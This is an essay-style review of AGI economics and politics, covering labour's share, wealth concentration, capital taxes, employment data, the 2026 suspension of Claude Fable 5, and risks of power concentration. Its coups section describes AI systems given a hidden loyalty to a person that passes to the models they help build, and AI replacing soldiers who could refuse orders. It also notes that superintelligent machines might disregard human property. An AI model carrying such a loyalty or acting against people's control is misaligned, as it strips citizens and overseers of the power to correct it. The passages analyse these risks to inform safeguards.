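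Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) examines what happens after AGI can do every kind of valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. As compute becomes more plentiful, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Each person's wage approaches the value of the compute that could do the same job. If the compute needed to replace an hour of an accountant's work rents for $30, the accountant can still earn about $30 an hour. But compute keeps growing relative to the workforce, so labour's share of income approaches zero. The title refers to how little output would fall if everyone stopped working.

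Wages could also fall in absolute terms if something important stays scarce. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2019) consider machines that act as extra workers in an economy with a limited supply of land or another resource. The machines raise the value of that resource and lower the value of labour. A government could tax the resource owners' gains, because the owners did nothing to earn them.

### Who would own the machines

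About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that these homes would help them much. A cheap house isn't used to make robots, chips or energy, and most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people, rather than from the land. By comparison, the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

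Company shares are more likely to benefit from automation, but the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent. If rising profits made these shares worth $10 trillion more, people in the poorest half would gain an average of about $600 each, and those in the richest 1 percent about $1.6 million.

Ownership of AI itself is even more concentrated. Growiec and colleagues attribute this to the fact that frontier models are expensive to train and their owners can quickly copy them onto any available hardware, which favours a few winners. Many of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to ordinary savers. By Trammell and Patel's count, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. They think the main reason is that outsiders struggle to value secret technology,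 so small investors are willing to pay less for shares in these firms than large investors who can inspect them.

Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

### Frozen ranks or growing gaps

The blogger Rudolf Laine argues that people's places in the wealth distribution would become fixed. Today a poor person with an unusual talent can found a company and overtake someone who was born rich. If AI did the founding, inventing and managing better than anyone, rich people could buy all the talent they needed. As Astral Codex Ten restates the argument, everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at about the same rate. Someone who started with a thousand times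 more than a neighbour would still have a thousand times more a century later. Laine compares the best case to a richer, more static and more unequal Norway, where people live very well but can't change their position.

In the same post, Scott Alexander replies that people would still choose how much to save. He imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments that multiply a thousandfold in the first year after superintelligence. After that year, someone who invested half the payment has $25 million, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000. People alive at the start could also invest for centuries before later generations were born. The largest wealth gaps might then be between old and young rather than between today's billionaires and everyone else.

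Alexander also points out that fortunes shrink when parents divide them among many children, though he doubts this would matter much, since some rich people would have few. He puts more weight on politics. Voters who tolerate large fortunes because entrepreneurs make the economy grow might be less patient with immortal billionaires who do no work, and he thinks it fairly likely that governments would intervene. (This assumes that voters would still have the power to make them.)

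Differences in saving can widen wealth gaps quickly even when everyone earns the same return. Suppose two households each own $100,000 and earn 20 percent a year on it. If one reinvests 90 percent of its income, its wealth grows by 18 percent a year. If the other reinvests half, its wealth grows by 10 percent. After thirty years the first household has $14.3 million, about eight times the second's $1.7 million.

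The thrifty household spends $2,000 in the first year, against its neighbour's $10,000, but after 23 years it can spend more than its neighbour and still reinvest 90 percent. With a return of 5 percent, closer to what savers earn today, the wealth gap after thirty years would be less than two to one. The same difference in saving habits matters much more when growth is faster.

The example contradicts the strict version of Laine's claim, because ranks can change. But it gives poor people little reason for hope. The thrifty household would need about 131 years to catch up with a billionaire who reinvested half, and it would never catch up if both reinvested 90 percent. Someone who owned nothing would have nothing to reinvest.

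Trammell and Patel expect wealth gaps to keep growing, because rich people have tended both to save more and to earn higher returns. In the past, new capital limited this divergence by making workers more valuable and earlier capital less so, but full automation would remove this limit. Spendthrift heirs have also broken up many fortunes, but owners might use trusts, or AI systems that reliably follow instructions, to stop their descendants from spending the money. A family that did spend its fortune could hardly earn it back. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those among the richest people at the time of automation who saved most and took the right amount of risk.

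### Taxes on capital and the objections to them

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they kept in case they lived longer, so a tax on bequests should do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living. Governments could also make it easier for small savers to pool their money, push fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, or require rich people to spend a minimum part of their wealth. A tax on land and other natural resources wouldn't discourage anyone from creating them, but they bring in only about 5 percent of world income, so taxing them would not be enough.

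The tax would have to be global because owners could move their capital quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor then puts all new investment in the other country and capital earns 5 percent a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital after about ten years. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes a year or less. A tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might also outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

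Several economists objected soon after the essay appeared in December 2025. Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. If people stayed even slightly useful, capital would have to accumulate without limit for its share to reach that level, but investors would add machines only while the returns covered their costs. AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year as better models replaced it, and savers might want another 3 percent for waiting. A $100,000 machine would then have to earn $33,000 a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income.

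This is a good argument against treating a labour share of zero as inevitable, but an economy where workers receive 20 or 30 percent of income would still be much more unequal than today's. Machines also become obsolete largely because their replacements do more for the same price. The cost of replacing a worker could therefore keep falling, and the labour share with it, even if investors stopped adding to the total value of their machines.

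Albrecht also warns that a capital tax could hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on a return of 5 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax means that a machine must earn 10 percent to be worth building. Investors then skip projects that would earn between 5 and 10 percent, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. Making the tax worldwide wouldn't prevent this, because people could still avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it.

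A tax that lowers wages does serious harm while most people live on wages, but the harm shrinks as labour's share of national income falls. Suppose labour receives 5 percent of national income, and a tax that raises 10 percent of national income cuts wages by a tenth. Workers would lose 0.5 percent of national income in wages and could receive twenty times as much in payments. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), similarly argues that redistribution can obviously reduce inequality if a government can still collect the tax.

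Tom Holden, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), objects that taxing capital would do more damage after full automation than it does now. Today such a tax makes the economy somewhat smaller, but if capital were almost the only input, it would reduce each year's growth. Suppose capital earns 20 percent and owners reinvest 90 percent of their income, so the economy grows by 18 percent a year. A 25 percent tax on that income, paid out to people who spent it all, would cut growth to 13.5 percent. After thirty years the economy would be less than a third as large as it would have been without the tax. A public fund that reinvested the money instead could avoid most of this loss.

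Holden would rather tax consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that, in their simplest model, a flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally among everyone would not discourage saving. But it would let ownership keep concentrating, because someone who reinvests nearly everything pays very little tax for a long time. Consumption taxes are enough for people who care only about living standards, while people who also worry about the power that comes with wealth have a reason to accept slower growth.

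Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. If autonomous AI systems later used most of the economy's resources for themselves, governments would tax those systems. They compare taxing AI systems to harvesting something that grows, such as a forest. Taking more now leaves less to take later, so the right rate depends on how impatient people are.

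The economist Tyler Cowen expects well-located homes to become extremely valuable and would consider taxing them more, along with health care and luxuries such as yachts. In *A final remark on AGI and taxation* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he adds that growth from AGI might let the United States handle its debt without higher taxes. He could be right about the budget, but many citizens could still be left without an income.

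Mowshowitz doubts the whole scenario and, like Tegmark, questions whether superintelligent machines would keep respecting human property. If AI systems could own capital and invest it better than people, people's share of wealth might shrink towards nothing, and today's billionaires would lose their position too.

### What could spread the gains

Competition between AI companies could keep their owners from capturing most of the value AI creates. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and most of the rest went to consumers. With AI, some of the value would go to the owners of the chips, power stations and land that the systems need. Competition mainly lowers prices, and it spreads ownership only to the extent that new companies have new owners.

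Cowen gives an extreme example in which one man could make the whole world's output with a single watt of energy. If he hoarded the output, he would earn no profit, so he would have to lower the price until others could buy it. This is a good reason to doubt that owners would consume everything themselves. But the man could sell mostly to other rich people in exchange for their land and companies, and someone with no income couldn't buy much even at very low prices.

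Pensions spread ownership, because a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies gives its members part of the profits whichever companies earn them. But pensions mainly help people who have already had good jobs. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares, and a young person who never earned a wage couldn't build up a pension in the usual way. A public fund that included everyone would fill this gap.

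Philanthropy could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to very rich donors, but it usually spreads goods and services rather than ownership. American foundations must pay out at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20 percent and paid out 5 would double in size about every five years. Its trustees would control more capital each year even as they gave more away. Donors could spread ownership by giving their shares to the public.

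Some people will also prefer a human nurse, teacher or musician to a better machine. If a fifth of all income went to such services, the labour share couldn't fall much below 20 percent, and in an economy a hundred times larger the people providing them could earn very high wages. But rich owners might reinvest most of their income. If the economy as a whole reinvested 90 percent, and people spent a fifth of the rest on human services, workers would receive only 2 percent of total income. Trammell and Patel also point out that the preference has to last once good machine versions become plentiful. Demand for human services would spread income at first, and would spread ownership only if the workers managed to save.

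### What employment data show so far

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young Americans. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. After allowing for firm-wide changes, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Their August 2026 update found that there was no widespread displacement, but that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

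The pattern fits AI doing the routine work that firms used to give beginners. But researchers didn't assign AI to firms at random, and young programmers may also have suffered because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm rules out some other explanations, but it can't rule out another change that affected only junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI.

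Broader studies have found little change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers adopted chatbots rapidly, but the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent on pay or hours. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution examined how the mix of American occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology, but this had begun before ChatGPT's release.

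*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites two further studies with opposite findings. One found that, before chatbots arrived, employment in Europe grew in occupations exposed to AI. The other found that AI adoption reduced employment across local labour markets in the United States. The effects seem to depend on the kind of AI, the country and the jobs involved.

These studies can detect whether employers are hiring fewer people for particular jobs, but they are of little use for predicting the effects of AGI, because they cover systems that mostly still need a person to use them. Full automation would remove that need. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise until shortly before machines learn the last tasks, so good employment figures today are compatible with a later collapse in wages. Job losses among young programmers don't show that a collapse is coming either,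 because new kinds of work have often replaced old ones.

Data on whether machines have begun to replace workers in general would be more informative. If workers' share of income keeps falling in industries that add a lot of AI, even as computing gets cheaper, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in those industries is probably above 1. Capital's share of income in American non-farm business has recently reached 44 percent, but Trammell and Patel note that the figure for the whole economy is lower and steadier.

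In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses a more direct test of whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself. Economists could add up all the wages that go into a new data centre or robot, including those at the mines, chip factories and power stations that supply it. People are still a bottleneck if wages make up $40 of every $100 of cost, but if that share falls to $1 and keeps falling, machines are close to building machines without human labour.

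To learn whether wealth would then concentrate, researchers would also need to follow the same households for many years and record how much they save, what those savings earn after tax, and how much they own in private companies. If poorer households that received shares kept them and earned the same returns as billionaires, the spiral would be much weaker than Trammell and Patel expect. If most of these households sold their shares within a few years, giving people assets once wouldn't be enough to prevent concentration.

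## Could citizens keep political power if rulers no longer needed them?

A tax on capital or a public fund would support citizens only as long as they could make the government maintain it. Governments have had practical reasons to listen to ordinary people, because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AGI could remove each of these reasons, even in a country that still held elections.

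The US federal government got about 84 percent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes in fiscal year 2024, so it loses money when large numbers of people are sick, untrained or on strike. If most income went to the owners of machines, the government could tax those owners instead, and a general strike would cost it little.

Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese government replaced him and found commanders who would. A government with an army of obedient robots wouldn't need people willing to carry out such orders.

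Rulers have often needed people without giving them a vote. American planters depended on enslaved workers, and foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce but have no say in its government. Workers gain power when they can stop working and nobody can force them back. Qatar's citizens live very well, although the state could largely do without their labour. AGI would remove one source of popular power, and whether citizens kept political power would depend on how strong the other sources were.

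### Rulers who stop investing in people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. Suppose educating a child costs a government $150,000 and raises the tax that child later pays by $400,000 over a working life. Even a selfish ruler would pay for the education. If AI cut the extra tax to $20,000, the ruler would pay for it only out of kindness or because voters insisted.

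Drago and Laine argue that the incentive to fund schools will disappear even if, as some people reply, parents always want human teachers. Like cousin_it, they expect governments that spend money on the public to lose out to competitors. They cite ancient weapons as a precedent for technology changing who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth became more widely spread.

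On this account, the first sign would be companies hiring fewer beginners, followed by layoffs that start with junior staff and move up. The drop in employment among young Americans in exposed jobs is consistent with this, though it has other possible causes. Governments would then get more of their revenue from companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when ordinary countries' budgets look more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's.

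That is a poor indicator by itself, because a government that taxed AI profits heavily to pay everyone a dividend would have the same kind of budget. What the government spent the money on would be much more informative.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho notes that industrial countries built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. He argues that if elites no longer depended on workers for production or defence, they would have no reason to support a basic income and might also try to undo public education. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

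Carvalho thinks companies could also gain power. Governments competing for an advantage might give AI companies special, lenient laws, which would help those companies buy up businesses in energy, transport and other industries. The companies could eventually cut off services to a country that displeased them, much as a national strike does now. People might also put less effort into learning skills that machines had mastered, which would make them even easier to replace. The early signs would be special laws for AI firms, takeovers outside the technology industry, and falling skills among students and workers.

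### Institutions that drift without a plot

In both of these arguments, somebody powerful stands to gain from neglecting the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody wanted them to. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

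Imagine a benefits office whose staff overrule a tenth of an AI system's recommendations. A review finds that the staff are wrong more often than the system, so the minister tells them to overrule it less. Later the AI drafts new regulations that are more accurate but run to 40,000 pages, and the staff need another AI to explain them. Every step improves the service. After ten years voters can still replace the minister, but a new minister can't understand the rules well enough to change them.

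Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe form of disempowerment. In the mild form, people are rich and still hold elections, but they have less and less influence over the economy and the government. In the severe form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

They also argue that relying on the state to fix the economy could weaken citizens, even if it made incomes more equal. Citizens who live on government payments, such as those from a public fund, lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the government gains influence over them. Using the state to protect culture, for example by deciding which AI-made content people may see, has the same drawback.

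The first evidence of drift would be in administrative data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch is machine-made. They would also measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and ordinary capital.

Such measurements matter because the theory is otherwise hard to test. People would see growth and good public services if nothing were wrong, but they might also see them if the theory were true, since prosperity could hide the loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while a few important tasks still required people, those people would keep some leverage.

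### A small group that seizes power

Citizens could lose political power suddenly, through a coup, rather than over decades. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), a Forethought report, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. The most likely culprits are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The report makes no claim about how many of them would want to seize power.

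Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the next generation they help build. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for strategy, propaganda or weapons development. Plotters might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

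Citizens could lose political power while most of them still had jobs and paid taxes, so a healthy labour market would not show that their power was secure. Warning signs would include one AI project pulling far ahead of the others, executives or officials reserving the strongest models for themselves, and a head of state demanding that military systems take orders from him directly. AI systems with a hidden loyalty to a person or small group might give the public no warning.

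### How well the comparison with oil states holds

Drago and Laine take their title from the "resource curse", the idea that countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to be worse governed because their rulers don't need to tax their citizens. Scholars have disputed the evidence for more than twenty years.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries whose oil exports made up a larger share of their economy were less democratic five years later, after allowing for their income, their religion and how democratic they already were. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments tax little and spend freely, they can afford more repression, and fewer of their people move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make citizens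 more demanding.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that countries with oil differ from other countries in many other ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already undemocratic when it found oil. Using data that went back to the nineteenth century for some countries, they compared each country with itself before and after it came to rely on oil or minerals. They also compared its political path with that of similar countries without these resources. Countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

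Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. During that decade, many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the profit themselves. If this explanation is right, the political effect of AI wealth depends on who receives it. Politicians would depend on AI companies if the companies kept the profits, as Carvalho fears. A state that collected the profits itself would be in the same position as an oil government after nationalisation, which is a good reason to make a public fund hard for the government of the day to spend.

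Even among oil dictatorships, rulers have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power in 1970 during a rebellion.

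Oman fits the second of Drago and Laine's two reasons better than the first. The sultan didn't need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect anyone after AGI, because a government with good enough surveillance and autonomous weapons could detect and stop a revolt early. Omanis also got hospitals but not the power to dismiss their ruler, so even the better oil autocracy is far from egalitarian.

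Norway is the most hopeful case. It had been a stable democracy with competent officials, working courts and a critical press for decades before it found oil in 1969. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. In this respect, the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea.

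However, most of Norway's revenue doesn't come from oil, so its government still depends heavily on people who work. Kuwait is closer to the situation AGI might create, because oil provides around 90 percent of its government's revenue. It has had an elected parliament since the 1960s, but its emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Those emirs always had much more power than a Norwegian king, so Kuwait doesn't show what would happen to a full democracy with the same budget.

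The comparison with oil states also understates how much AI could change. Their rulers still need human soldiers, police and clerks, and they know that the oil may run out or lose its value. A government with AGI might not need those workers or have to worry about losing its source of wealth.

### Norms, elections and courts

Many people would say that governments obey voters because of constitutions and habits, regardless of who pays the taxes. The support for the elderly that Trammell and Ho cite is good evidence for this. Pensioners can't strike and don't serve in the army, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Still, pensioners have working children, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them later.

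Wealth seems to protect democracies too. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Few democracies above that income have fallen since, though Thailand's did in 2006. AGI could raise every democracy far above that income. But the rich democracies in their data all needed their citizens' work, so we can't tell from the data whether wealth would be enough to protect a democracy that didn't.

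On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Parliament and the courts performed their constitutional roles, but the court noted that parliament had been able to vote in time because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots that obeyed only the president might have kept the lawmakers out.

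Strong institutions would probably protect citizens better against neglect by their rulers, which takes years and gives voters several chances to object, than against a coup carried out with obedient machines. They might not do much to stop power drifting away from citizens if most voters liked the results.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against an AI developer. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off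 everyone, including Americans.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter. Its legal basis was most likely a 2018 export control law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

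The government worried that hostile users could get around the safeguards on Fable. Anthropic replied that the weakness it had seen was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on June 30, after the company added safeguards. Users got Fable back the next day.

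Without a judge's order or a new vote in Congress, one department caused a company to withdraw a product it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. This should reassure anyone who fears that an AI company will become more powerful than the state, but it is less reassuring to anyone who fears the state's own power. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again about a week before the public regained Fable. During that time, officials had a frontier model and decided who else could have one. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, which could make the models safer but would also give the government access to them before its citizens.

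Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair procedure. Under such a law, a court could at least compare the government's reasons with a published standard.

Courts have given Anthropic some protection in another dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On March 3 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws (A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, 2026). Later that month a judge suspended one of the designations and wrote that the government's measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

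But the courts were slow and disagreed with each other. In April an appeals court left the other designation in place even though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In late August, almost six months after the designations, a judge ruled against the blacklist, and Axios expected the government to appeal. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that after one of the rulings in Anthropic's favour, a senior Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a designated risk. Although a wealthy company can survive six months of litigation, a coup could be over in a night, before any court had ruled on it.

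### Safeguards and their limits

If rulers no longer need human soldiers, who can refuse orders, one remedy is to build AI that can refuse them too. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This would restore part of the protection South Korea's reluctant soldiers provided. It would fail if the ruler could change the law first, or if the law already allowed what he wanted. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was largely about uses the government considered lawful. A company can set stricter limits than the law, but then its executives decide how an elected government may use the company's AI.

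Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's systems, a hidden loyalty in one company's models would affect only a quarter of the army. That might still be enough for a coup, since some have needed only a few battalions. Using several suppliers also protects less against a head of state than against a disloyal company, because all the suppliers answer to the same government.

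Published rules for how models behave let journalists, voters and rival companies notice when a developer changes them. These rules help little if military models follow different ones, as Abiri warned they might, or if a model doesn't follow its rules, so Davidson and colleagues want outside experts to examine the models and the data and code that developers use to train them. But auditors can check only what a company or government lets them see, and they may know much less about the technology than the people they are checking. An auditor who depends on the company for fees also has a reason to be less thorough.

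A constitutional right to an income would address neglect more directly. A simple majority can repeal an ordinary law, while amending the US constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. An unconditional right to an equal share of AI revenue would also give officials less chance to punish critics by stopping their payments. But judges have no army or treasury, so if a government ignored them and no longer needed its citizens' cooperation, the right would do very little to protect those citizens.

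Carvalho suggests filling some seats in the legislature by lot, since it is harder to buy influence over politicians when nobody knows in advance who they will be. He also suggests that competition authorities try to limit companies' control over the economy, rather than look mainly at whether consumers overpay. Authorities could do this only while they were still strong enough to confront the companies.

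Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. They still think safeguards would reduce the risk substantially, because one person can't remove all of them alone, and because some leaders would only consider a coup if they saw an easy opportunity. This is plausible if the safeguards are in place before the opportunity arises. Safeguards would do much less to prevent a gradual drift of power away from citizens, because an AI system that obeyed the law perfectly would also help a parliament that voted, one sensible reform at a time, to leave more decisions to machines.

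### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The three accounts predict different things, and researchers could start collecting most of the evidence now.

| What researchers might observe | Account it would support |
|---|---|
| As governments get more revenue from AI companies, they spend less on schools and health, especially where elections are weak | *The Intelligence Curse* |
| Officials and managers overrule AI less each year, even where elections are strong and no leader gains from it | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
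| A few people gain personal control of military AI or the best models, while employment and public spending hardly change | *AI-Enabled Coups* |

Spending data would be the easiest to get, because most governments publish their budgets. Researchers could use Haber and Menaldo's method, comparing each country with itself as its revenue from AI grew. If governments that got half their revenue from AI companies still spent as much on ordinary people as before, Drago and Laine's argument would look much weaker, at least for democracies. If only the democracies kept up this spending, that would support the view that elections can replace economic leverage.

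An agency could test for drift by recording how often its staff changed an AI recommendation and whether they could explain the decisions they approved. A falling rate of changes wouldn't prove much, since the AI might be getting better. A more direct test would be whether officials could reverse an AI-run policy within a year or two when voters elect a party that promises to do so. If they could, people would still control that policy.

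Trends are less useful for predicting a coup, because the conditions for one could appear within months. Legislators would learn more from a current list of who can give orders to military AI systems, who can change those systems' instructions, and who has access to models the public can't use.

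## Is widely spread AI power stable?

If many people had powerful AI, anyone plotting to seize the state would face opponents with powerful AI of their own. But a few of those people might want to kill as many others as they could, and some governments might attack because they expected to be attacked. Widely spread AI power can last only if such attacks rarely succeed on a huge scale.

### The black ball

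In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are useful technologies, grey ones are somewhat harmful, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make such a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

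Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at making states cooperate. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use a weapon capable of such devastation whatever the punishment. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

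Herd makes a similar argument about AI. He compares powerful AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. An ordinary gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but the owner of a powerful AI can use it to design new weapons or a better AI. Defenders would have to be able to stop every kind of weapon, because an attacker would need only one that worked. The first person to use a new weapon might win outright, so even people who would rather leave others alone would have a reason to strike early. He thinks this kind of contest favours the most vicious people. To prevent it, somebody would have to monitor nearly every computer and factory, and would then hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid.

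Herd does not apply this to today's open models, which he thinks probably make the world safer. He also says he would be undecided between spreading power and concentrating it if he weren't worried about AI that nobody can control. Each extra developer increases the chance that somebody builds such an AI.

### Ten actors and a million

Suppose each person or organisation with a dangerous AI independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The annual chance that at least one of them does so is 0.001 percent if there are ten of them and 63 percent if there are a million (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000).

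Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a model of this kind to predict that human civilisation would probably last only decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how people behave. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) works through two cases. About 180,000 people published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving for 3.8 years. If only 2,755 organisations had the money and equipment to create one, the figure would rise to 251 years.

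Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, but it can be roughly checked against airline pilots. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed airliners in Namibia in 2013 and in the French Alps in 2015. There are roughly 300,000 airline pilots in the world, so two cases in the ten years from 2013 is one per 1.5 million pilot-years, excluding crashes with a disputed cause. One in a million therefore seems reasonable for killing a planeload of strangers. Presumably far fewer people want to kill everyone, and most who tried would fail. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but nobody died. The cult had used a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that a good AI adviser might have pointed out.

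Defence and limits on access can change the result enormously.

| Actors | Share of attacks that defences stop | Chance of catastrophe per year | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
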